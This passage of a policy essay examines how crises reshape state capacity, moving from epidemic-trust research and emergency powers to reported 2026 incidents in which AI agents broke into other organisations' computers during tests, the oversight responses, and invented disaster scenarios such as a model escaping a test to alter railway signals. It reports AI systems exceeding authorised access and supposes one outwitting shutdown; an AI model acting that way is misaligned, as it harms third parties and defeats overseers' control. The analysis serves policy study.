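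Eichengreen and colleagues measured each person's exposure to epidemics as the average share of the country's population that epidemics affected each year when the person was 18 to 25. They took the numbers from an international disaster database covering 47 epidemics and pandemics since 1970. More than half of the people interviewed had no exposure. The highest exposure was 0.032, or an average of 3.2% of the population affected each year.

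They then compared people of different ages while allowing for income, education, birth year and differences between countries. The table shows how much lower trust was for someone with the highest exposure than for someone with none. The strictest version compares only people interviewed in the same country in the same year, so they were judging the same government.

| Positive answer | Average | Preferred model | Strictest model |
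|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the national government | 50% | 5.1 points lower | 1.6 points lower |
| Approval of the country's leader | 51% | 6.2 points lower | 1.9 points lower |
| Confidence in honest elections | 51% | 7.2 points lower | 3.8 points lower |

The differences in the last column are much smaller but still statistically significant. Eichengreen and colleagues explain that everyone in this comparison may have lived through the same epidemic, at different ages. If the epidemic reduced older people's trust too, the comparison measures only the extra loss among the young.

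Several checks support the interpretation. People who lived through an epidemic between the ages of 2 and 17, or between 26 and 33, showed no comparable effect. Exposure at 18 to 25 reduced confidence in the health system but not in the army, banks, the media or other people. Diseases that do not spread between people, such as cancer and diabetes, had no such effect on political trust. People exposed at 18 to 25 were also less likely to vote and more likely to demonstrate or sign petitions.

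The effect is weak or absent in many circumstances. It comes from large epidemics, roughly the top 2% of exposures. At the sample's average exposure of 0.002, the preferred model implies a loss of only about 0.3 points in confidence in the government. There is no significant effect in non-democracies, where people may expect less of their rulers or be afraid to criticise them. The effect also fades within up to two decades. The loss is greatest among people interviewed at 26 to 35 and has almost disappeared among those aged 36 to 45, a median of 19 years after the exposure.

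Weak governments seem to lose more trust. When a government in the bottom half for strength was in power during the epidemic, the highest exposure reduced confidence in the national government by a further 12.9 points. Under stronger governments, exposure had almost no effect on that confidence, although approval of leaders still fell. This suggests that a competent response protects trust, but the evidence is indirect. The measure of strength combines a government's unity, its power in the legislature and its popular support, but not its public health expertise. Eichengreen and colleagues also had no data on how governments responded to the older epidemics, so they inferred that weak governments had responded slowly because weak governments were slower to act against COVID-19.

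The paper's replication package (2023) made its data and code public, and no failed replication seems to have been published. A separate study by the political scientists Ore Koren and Nils Weidmann, described in Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Beyond health*, also found that disease outbreaks cause political mistrust. The clearest conflicting evidence comes from the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016. Flückiger and colleagues (2019) found that trust in the central government and the police rose more in regions with more Ebola, particularly where the authorities had responded well. An epidemic can therefore increase trust even in poor countries with weak institutions.

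*Revenge of the Experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2020), a companion paper, may be more relevant to a technical agency. It used a survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries and found that living through an epidemic when young reduced trust in scientists, mostly among people with little scientific training, but did not change views of science as an endeavour. Living through an epidemic when young was also associated with lower rates of child vaccination. People who accept that a danger is real may still not believe the experts the government sends to deal with it.

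### Emergencies that weaken the checks on government

An emergency can also leave leaders with more power and fewer people able to stop them, the opposite of what happened to American health officers. About 90% of the world's constitutions specify who may declare a state of emergency and what powers follow, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. These provisions let a government act before the legislature or the courts have time to respond, but a leader can also use them to escape legislative and judicial control for longer.

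In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase. If, hypothetically, democratic institutions declined in 4 of every 100 years without an emergency, they would decline in 7 of every 100 years with one. At those rates, most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage to democracy.

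It is harder to establish whether the emergency causes the decline. A war or an attempted coup could prompt a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy in other ways. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may look for a reason to declare an emergency. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), an earlier version of Lührmann and Rooney's paper, put the increase at 59% and compared emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse. The gap between the two estimates is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

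In Turkey, it is difficult to tell whether emergency rule caused democratic decline or was a symptom of it. After soldiers tried to overthrow the government in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan ruled under a state of emergency for two years and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, including thousands of judges and prosecutors. He could hardly have done this so fast without emergency powers, but he had been pressuring judges and journalists for years before the coup attempt. The Israel Democracy Institute notes that Hungary's decline also began earlier, in 2010, a decade before Prime Minister Viktor Orbán obtained the power to rule by decree during the pandemic. In 2022, his government replaced the pandemic emergency with a new one based on the war in Ukraine.

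A better test would compare countries that faced similar crises but differed in whether they declared an emergency. Even that would be inconclusive, because leaders choose whether to declare one. Recording what each emergency allowed would also help. V-Dem, the Gothenburg institute that published both papers, did something like this during COVID-19, using nine criteria to identify emergency measures that broke democratic standards. One criterion was an expansion of executive power without an expiry date and oversight.

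*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, tentatively concludes that terrorism could lead to democratic decline less through formal emergency powers than through a larger apparatus of repression and a populist politics hostile to opposition. It warns that the theory and evidence are thin. If the essay is right, a government can become more dangerous to its citizens without any decree, by building what Mann called infrastructural power, such as better police databases.

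An emergency that strengthens the executive can weaken the regulator of a dangerous technology. The Turkish government had more authority in 2018 than in 2015, but an inspector it could dismiss by decree would have been less likely to report that a favoured company's product was unsafe. Of the six components of state capacity, such an emergency increases legal authority but reduces independence and probably information.

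### Where trust held or recovered

South Korea rebuilt its disease agency after failing to handle an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) well in 2015. The outbreak infected 186 people there and killed 38, and the government angered the public by at first refusing to name the hospitals where it was spreading. Legislators then required the authorities to publish such information, gave them stronger powers to trace contacts, and allowed faster approval of tests. When COVID-19 arrived, officials held daily briefings and tested people on a large scale within weeks. The governing party won 180 of 300 seats in the April 2020 election, and that September the government turned the disease centre into a more independent agency. The election took place during the early COVID-19 rally, so the size of the victory overstates the lasting effect. Still, unlike in the United States, a loss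 of trust led to more powers, along with a duty to be open about how officials used them. Japan similarly replaced its discredited nuclear regulator after Fukushima.

Denmark limited its health authorities' powers while public trust in them stayed high. In March 2020 its parliament unanimously gave the government wide emergency powers that would expire after a year. The government's first draft of a permanent law drew weeks of protests. The version that took effect in March 2021 required ministers to put major restrictions before a parliamentary committee, which could block them. Like Ohio's law, it gave legislators a veto, but the Danish parties negotiated it together, and it left the health authorities with the measures they might need in another epidemic.

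The Danish government also made a serious mistake. In November 2020 it ordered farmers to kill all of the country's mink, about 15 million animals, to stop a mutated form of the virus, and then admitted that it had no legal authority to order healthy herds killed. The minister responsible resigned, and an official commission later called the prime minister's statements grossly misleading. Denmark kept its people's trust despite such errors. Independent bodies could investigate them, and politicians faced consequences for them.

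Some experimental evidence suggests that openness helps agencies build trust. Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Danes and Americans different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. When the description was frank about the vaccine's drawbacks, fewer people were willing to take it, but trust in the health authorities rose. Vague reassurance reduced both willingness and trust. An agency under pressure for quick results has a reason to hide bad news, but the public may then trust it less in the next emergency.

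Denmark and South Korea are rich countries with capable administrations, and Danes had unusually high trust in their government before the pandemic. The same methods might not have worked in the United States, where the parties were already far apart. New Zealand began with similar advantages but had a harder time. Its government won a landslide in October 2020 after keeping the virus out, but in early 2022 protesters against vaccine mandates occupied the grounds of parliament for more than three weeks. A royal commission concluded in 2024 that some vaccine requirements were reasonable, but that others were too broad or lasted too long and had damaged social cohesion.

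## What the AI incidents of 2026 did to oversight

In the second half of 2026, several companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The break-ins caused no known deaths, and most exposed no personal data. At a Senate hearing in September, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety research company Apollo Research called them "our warning shots", meaning events short of catastrophe that could alert people to greater dangers.

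The incidents are an early, small test of whether AI accidents strengthen government. The US government had been changing its oversight of AI since the spring, and some of the changes that look like responses to the incidents came before anyone had heard of them.

### The incidents

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes OpenAI's announcement five days later that its models had done it. The models had been taking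 part in an internal evaluation, and nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own soon afterwards and reported a fourth by September. In all four, its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests. Meta disclosed a testing incident in August.

Two later cases drew attention mainly because the developers were slow to disclose them. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later,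 after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

In each case, governments depended heavily on what the company or its victim chose to disclose. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried at the September hearing that policymakers do not know how many incidents have occurred, because companies may never report many of them.

### Letters, a hearing and a voluntary accord

Members of Congress reacted within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, but nearly everything that followed was a request or a promise:

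| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 31 July | A Republican and a Democrat on the House homeland security committee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| 3 August | Five senators ask the administration to work with Congress on a law for evaluating frontier models |
| 10 August | House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic and call for hearings |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opens an investigation into OpenAI |
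| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a voluntary safety accord |
| 30 September | Hawley's subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" |
| Early October | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy |
| By mid-October | The European Union's AI Office opens an investigation into the Hugging Face breach |
| 3 December | The White House announces dates for carrying out the accord |

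The letters had limited results. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that 29 lawmakers, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, asked OpenAI to explain itself. Both companies replied, but on 2 September the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said that neither reply was good enough and that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, so the companies could decide how much to answer.

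OpenAI disclosed more than American law clearly required. It published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, run its own investigation. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the September hearing, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

At that hearing, Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, asked Congress to consider strict liability, which would hold a company responsible without proof of fault if an agent injured someone or damaged critical infrastructure. Other senators worried that restrictions would help China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar concern. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat,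 doubted that China's government would let rogue agents operate freely when it restricts the internet so severely. The disagreement did not follow party lines, which makes a compromise more plausible than it was on gun laws after mass shootings.

The administration chose self-regulation. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

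1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord somewhat resembles the inspectorate that American utilities founded after Three Mile Island, but the utilities all shared that one body, and their insurer charged badly run plants more. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board.

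In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committees by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet every deadline before any auditor has completed an assessment.

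Legislators have more demanding proposals ready. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, an article in favour of regulation, lists several, and others appear in reports of the September debate:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules |
| Bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models |
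| Bill by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Require incident reports and tests by government-assigned evaluators before release |
| Senator Mark Kelly's framework | Give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels and the safeguards for each |
| Expert report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom | Let the state license auditors and order companies to shut down dangerous models |

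Two of the House bills have sponsors from both parties, but all five were still proposals at the end of November. Congress may have an opportunity to legislate, but it has missed such opportunities before. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, and that Congress did little about it.

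### Which reporting laws applied

No American federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken out of a test. Some states and the European Union have reporting rules, but the incidents mostly fell outside them or on their edges:

| Rule | Deadline | Effect on the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force, but no breakout clearly met its definition |
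| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Not in force until the beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, though it may not have had to |

California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which include the loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. The 2026 breaches seem to have hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face breach in July. If the breach had happened in January 2027, the reporting deadline would have been shorter, but OpenAI probably still would not have had to report it.

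The European definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches. That guidance is not binding, but OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. Officials there judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, the first test of how they will enforce the act against a frontier developer. The Commission's power to enforce these duties happened to begin just when it was needed, in August 2026, on a date legislators had set two years earlier.

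Hacking laws are an awkward substitute because the main federal statute requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. On 29 September a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". A ruling against OpenAI could have more practical effect than the reporting laws, but Ohm expects courts to issue a lot of confusing decisions under the existing statutes first.

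### The American testing centre

The agency with the most relevant expertise is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small unit of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and gave it its present name in autumn 2026. It tests models that developers submit voluntarily, and no law requires anyone to act on its results.

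CAISI was already struggling when Hugging Face discovered the breach. In April its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, announced expanded testing agreements with companies in May, but later that month the Commerce Department removed details of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website.

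Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, so the breach is unlikely to have caused it. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still running CAISI as well.

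The centre has probably lost technical knowledge too. In July, Transformer identified Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety. By the end of November, Kornbluh was describing him as a member of OpenAI's board. If that is correct, the centre has lost one of its best-known experts to a company whose models it tests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) also mentions departures but gives no number.

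Other parts of the government began losing staff well before the incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids and other essential systems, has lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, since Trump took office in January 2025. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that the agency's acting director planned earlier in 2026 to hire 300 replacements.

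#### Publication

The halt to CAISSI's public reports also came before the breach. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told the centre to pause them while the administration carried out an executive order of 2 June. Under that order, developers voluntarily submit models for review before release. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury are to develop the cyber tests in secret.

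Members of both parties criticised the pause. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised the centre's published work on security flaws in Chinese models and asked the White House to let it continue, in a letter released on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, asked the commerce secretary why the centre had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. His letter also cites an exception to the halt: in July the centre and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

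Secrecy is reasonable to a degree, since a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help criminals, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good. The administration has been reluctant to explain even the testing procedure. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to give a nonprofit key documents, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

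#### Money

CAISSI's regular budget is $10 million a year. The think tank IFP puts the total for the 2026 budget year at about $15 million, because the centre also had half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for roughly 43 specialists if the centre spent nothing on computing or anything else.

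The administration asked for $27 million for 2027. IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million to do everything the government's AI plan assigns to it. IFP is campaigning for a larger budget, but it publishes its costings, and its estimate for a minimal version of the centre is close to the administration's request.

A bill to establish the centre in law would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, almost a month before OpenAI's disclosure. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate budget law. The bill's larger benefit would be to prevent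 an administration from abolishing the centre or changing its purpose without asking Congress.

#### Independence

The White House began to take closer control of the centre in the spring. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that around April the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

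Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, and they have a point, because independence had given it little influence. On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used export-control power to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. CAISSI had apparently tested one of the models days before the order, but Transformer found that the test results had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members were fighting over.

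Before any of the summer's breaches became public, the order had shown that the government could take a leading AI model off the market in an afternoon. In Mann's terms, this was closer to despotic than infrastructural power. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five senators complained that the companies had no published standards to follow and no clear way to appeal. They argued that unpredictable orders would push customers towards Chinese models.

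Critics of the move to the White House fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to help the industry or the president. Nobody has produced evidence that this has happened, but the public would have trouble finding out because the centre has stopped publishing most of its results.

### Britain's institute

Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute, with far more resources. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISSI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times and reports more than three times as many staff. The two budget comparisons are roughly consistent, since the Associated Press counts only CAISSI's regular $10 million and Transformer also counts the loan.

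The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Those connections give it influence in government, but like CAISI, it cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model.

The British institute also seems to get more results from its voluntary access than CAISSI does. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos both list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none from CAISSI. This comparison may be unfair, since CAISSI's findings could be secret. But the British institute's methods appear to work without legal powers. One of its researchers explains in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that his team breaks through a model's safeguards,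 tells the company how, and then tests the repairs.

Britain founded the institute in 2023, without an AI disaster to prompt it. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, founded its own testing centre the same year, but in 2026 it is the weaker of the two. Since both date from 2023, the gap comes from later decisions about money, leadership and political backing.

### Public demand for control

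Americans want more caution than their government has imposed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Majorities of both parties' supporters said "too fast". A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

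Both polls were taken after the breaches, so they cannot show how much the breaches changed people's minds. People who want slower development also may not trust the agency in charge of it. After 2025, Democrats lost confidence in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when they objected to its new leaders, and an AI regulator run from the White House could have the same problem. The companies' attitude is more encouraging. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

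### A score for each component

The table compares early December 2026 with mid-July, just before the Hugging Face disclosure. "Unchanged" includes cases with no public sign of change, so some of them may have changed slightly.

| Component | US federal government | US states with reporting laws | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Unchanged | Unchanged, with an increase due in January | Up | Unchanged |
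| Expert staff | Down | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Access to information | Slightly up | Unchanged | Up | Unchanged |
| Money | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Independence | Down | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Public acceptance | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The incidents probably caused the gains in access to information. Companies published reports they might otherwise have kept private, and the AI Office is using its powers to request more information. The American gain is slight because it depends on the companies' goodwill and the public can no longer read most of CAISSI's findings. Europe's extra legal authority came from a timetable legislators had fixed before the incidents.

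The American losses are harder to attribute. The White House was taking closer control of CAISSI months before the breach, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move in October. The incidents may have sped up the move by making AI safety a matter for the president. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that the new body was created just after Trump met the companies' leaders. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AI accidents have therefore helped give intelligence officials more influence, an outcome that would be less surprising after an attack.

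Five months is also too short for a fair test. Congress took eight months to act after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, and each disaster killed more than 100 people. The 2026 breaches produced nothing as visible as a dead child or a wrecked airliner, and Congress has other demands on its time.

### The cryptography findings

Governments handled a different AI surprise much better in December. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on results its AI had found in lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack. NIST, which sets American encryption standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

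The same week, officials were dealing with separate, unpublished discoveries by AI companies about encryption already in use. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The next day, the administration and the companies repeated the government's view that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had told the government first and were withholding their methods.

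The agencies could answer quickly because they had employed cryptographers for decades and already had a remedy. In 2016, NIST began looking for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and it published its first finished standards in August 2024. In December 2026, officials only needed to speed up the move to those standards, which required no new law or agency.

NIST, which is also CAISI's parent body, had experts ready for one AI surprise while CAISI lacked a permanent director and had stopped publishing most of its work. Long investment in a particular skill made a large difference, which suggests that slow American bureaucracy is not the only reason AI oversight is weak.

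This comparison makes the cryptographers' response look somewhat better than it was. The companies briefed the government privately before they told the public, so officials may have had longer to prepare than the dates suggest. Assessing the problem quickly is also much easier than fixing it, and replacing the encryption on millions of machines will take years. NIST's experts had the evidence they needed because Anthropic had published its proofs, whereas Casar was still asking for the logs six weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach.

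## Which pattern a major AI disaster would follow

The break-ins of 2026 killed nobody, so they are a poor guide to how governments would respond to an AI disaster with hundreds of victims. People who fear an AI catastrophe have long disagreed about the effects of such a disaster. Some expect it to make strict controls possible, while others expect governments to misread it or respond by building AI faster.

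### Why a disaster might lead to restraint

Supporters of strict AI controls ask governments to make large sacrifices now to prevent a harm far worse than anything AI has done so far. A disaster might make a proposal to license powerful models seem moderate when it had seemed extreme a month earlier, as happened with safety approval for drugs in 1938.

A bolder version of the hopeful case holds that governments may not need a disaster before they act. An oil spill or a poisoned medicine seldom threatens the people who run a country, so they can wait until one happens. An AI system that nobody controlled would threaten presidents and generals along with everyone else, and leaders who understood this would treat it as they treat a hostile power. The favourite precedent is nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had set one off.

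Leaders who see AI as a threat could, however, decide that they must have it before their rivals do, as happened with nuclear weapons. The American government built an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on the terms, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war.

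### Why governments might waste the warning

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a clear disaster will almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than the superintelligence they fear most. A superintelligence would not make a mistake that let people stop it. If a weaker AI caused the disaster, AI companies could say that the remedy is better AI. For example, if a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, companies might ask for permission to rush ahead with systems that defend against pandemics.

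The supplement's main precedent is COVID-19. Some biosecurity experts had worried for years about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In August 2025 this research continued with few restrictions worldwide, and the subject had become more partisan. Nobody has settled whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but the possibility alone might have seemed reason enough to end the riskiest experiments. President Trump had ordered a pause in American funding for dangerous gain-of-function research that May, though this response took five years and came from a party that already suspected a leak.

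Other advocates of a halt to AI development have worked out what a successful warning shot would require. Their list has eight conditions:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The event happens | AI does no obvious harm until a system is too capable to stop |
| It comes early enough | Society is still coping with the damage when more dangerous AI arrives |
| It is vivid | Only specialists can see what went wrong |
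| It is sudden | The harm grows slowly and people get used to it |
| It surprises people | The public already expected this sort of thing |
| People blame AI | Investigators cannot show what part AI played |
| People turn against AI development | They want more AI to defend themselves |
| A good policy is ready | Nobody has drafted one that could pass |

Some of the disasters people mention most often do badly on this list. If a criminal used AI to design a virus, the virus might show no sign of that, and the company whose model was used might have deleted the conversation or might prefer to hide it. Hospitals would meanwhile be using AI to fight the outbreak. Frightening military robots might not turn people against AI either, because Ukraine presents its ground robots as a way to keep soldiers alive.

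A list of eight conditions makes nearly any event look like a failure. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 17%. But the conditions are not independent, since a vivid disaster is also more likely to surprise people, and past reforms have not needed all eight. Thalidomide harmed few Americans, and the 1962 drug law mostly addressed a different problem.

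Some campaigners for a pause add that people recognise a warning only if they already have some idea of the danger. Early reports of an AI disaster would be piecemeal, and journalists would probably start with familiar explanations such as a power failure or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest. The FDA's history supports this argument, because the agency was ready to explain what the elixir deaths meant.

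The need for preparation is a weaker objection than it seems, because people can prepare. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq and used the attacks of September 2001 to do it, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Officials who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a small AI disaster in the same way. So could officials who wanted to win an AI race, and they would have the support of some very rich companies.

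### Relying less on a warning

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise the assumption, shared by many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, that advances in AI will overcome any barriers between a new capability and its effects on society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change, which leaves room to reform institutions. They also want resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to the defence against AI risks, and call it the most neglected part of that defence today.

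An advocate of a halt could reply that governments would choose resilience to avoid restricting AI. After a cyberattack, for instance, they could pay for stronger defences and leave AI companies alone. Resilience also helps only with damage that a society can recover from. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think controlling the developers would not be enough.

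Both replies have merit, but they apply to different dangers. Backup generators keep a hospital running whoever caused the blackout, but they don't help against an AI system that can outwit everyone who tries to switch it off. Resilience does address the worry that a shock would leave a government too weak to deal with the next danger, because a government that recovers quickly has more money and staff left for regulation.

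### A laboratory accident with a clear cause

The kind of disaster matters as much as its size, as three invented cases illustrate. In the first, a company is testing an unreleased model on a scheduling problem. The model breaks out of the test and changes the signals on a railway line. Two trains collide, killing 180 people. The company's logs record every command the model gave.

The first reports would blame the railway, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) would probably trace the false signals to the company within weeks, because it has rail investigators ready and can force companies to hand over records. Individual members of Congress had no such power when they asked OpenAI for its logs in 2026.

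The investigators would have more trouble finding out why the model did it. *Will there be warning shots?* compares AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and change the design. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what caused it. Investigators might therefore learn that the company should have isolated its test from the internet, but not learn what to change in the model.

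Accidents at home do not usually unite a country. The opposition could blame the president for trusting AI companies to police themselves. But AI has not divided Congress along party lines, and neither party would have much reason to fear the other's power to inspect AI laboratories. A compromise therefore seems possible.

Several bills already before Congress would be relevant, though none fits perfectly. Even the bill on incident reports and testing before release would need new rules for the tests, because this model killed people during testing. Congress made a similar addition in response to the elixir deaths, giving the FDA a power that was not in the original bill.

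The biggest shortage would be of AI expertise. The government has many people who understand railway signals, but CAISI can afford only a few dozen AI specialists. It might have to borrow staff from Britain's AI institute or from the company under investigation.

A major AI disaster would most likely lead to limited restraints, such as mandatory test isolation, faster incident reports and legal liability. A general halt to AI development would be much harder to pass, as the House's vote against halting nuclear plant construction after Three Mile Island suggests.

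### An attack on the power grid during a conflict

In the second case, the United States is fighting another country when electricity fails in eleven states in January. Thirty million people lose power, some for nine days, and several hundred die in the cold. Intelligence agencies conclude that enemy hackers used an AI model to help find the grid's weaknesses.

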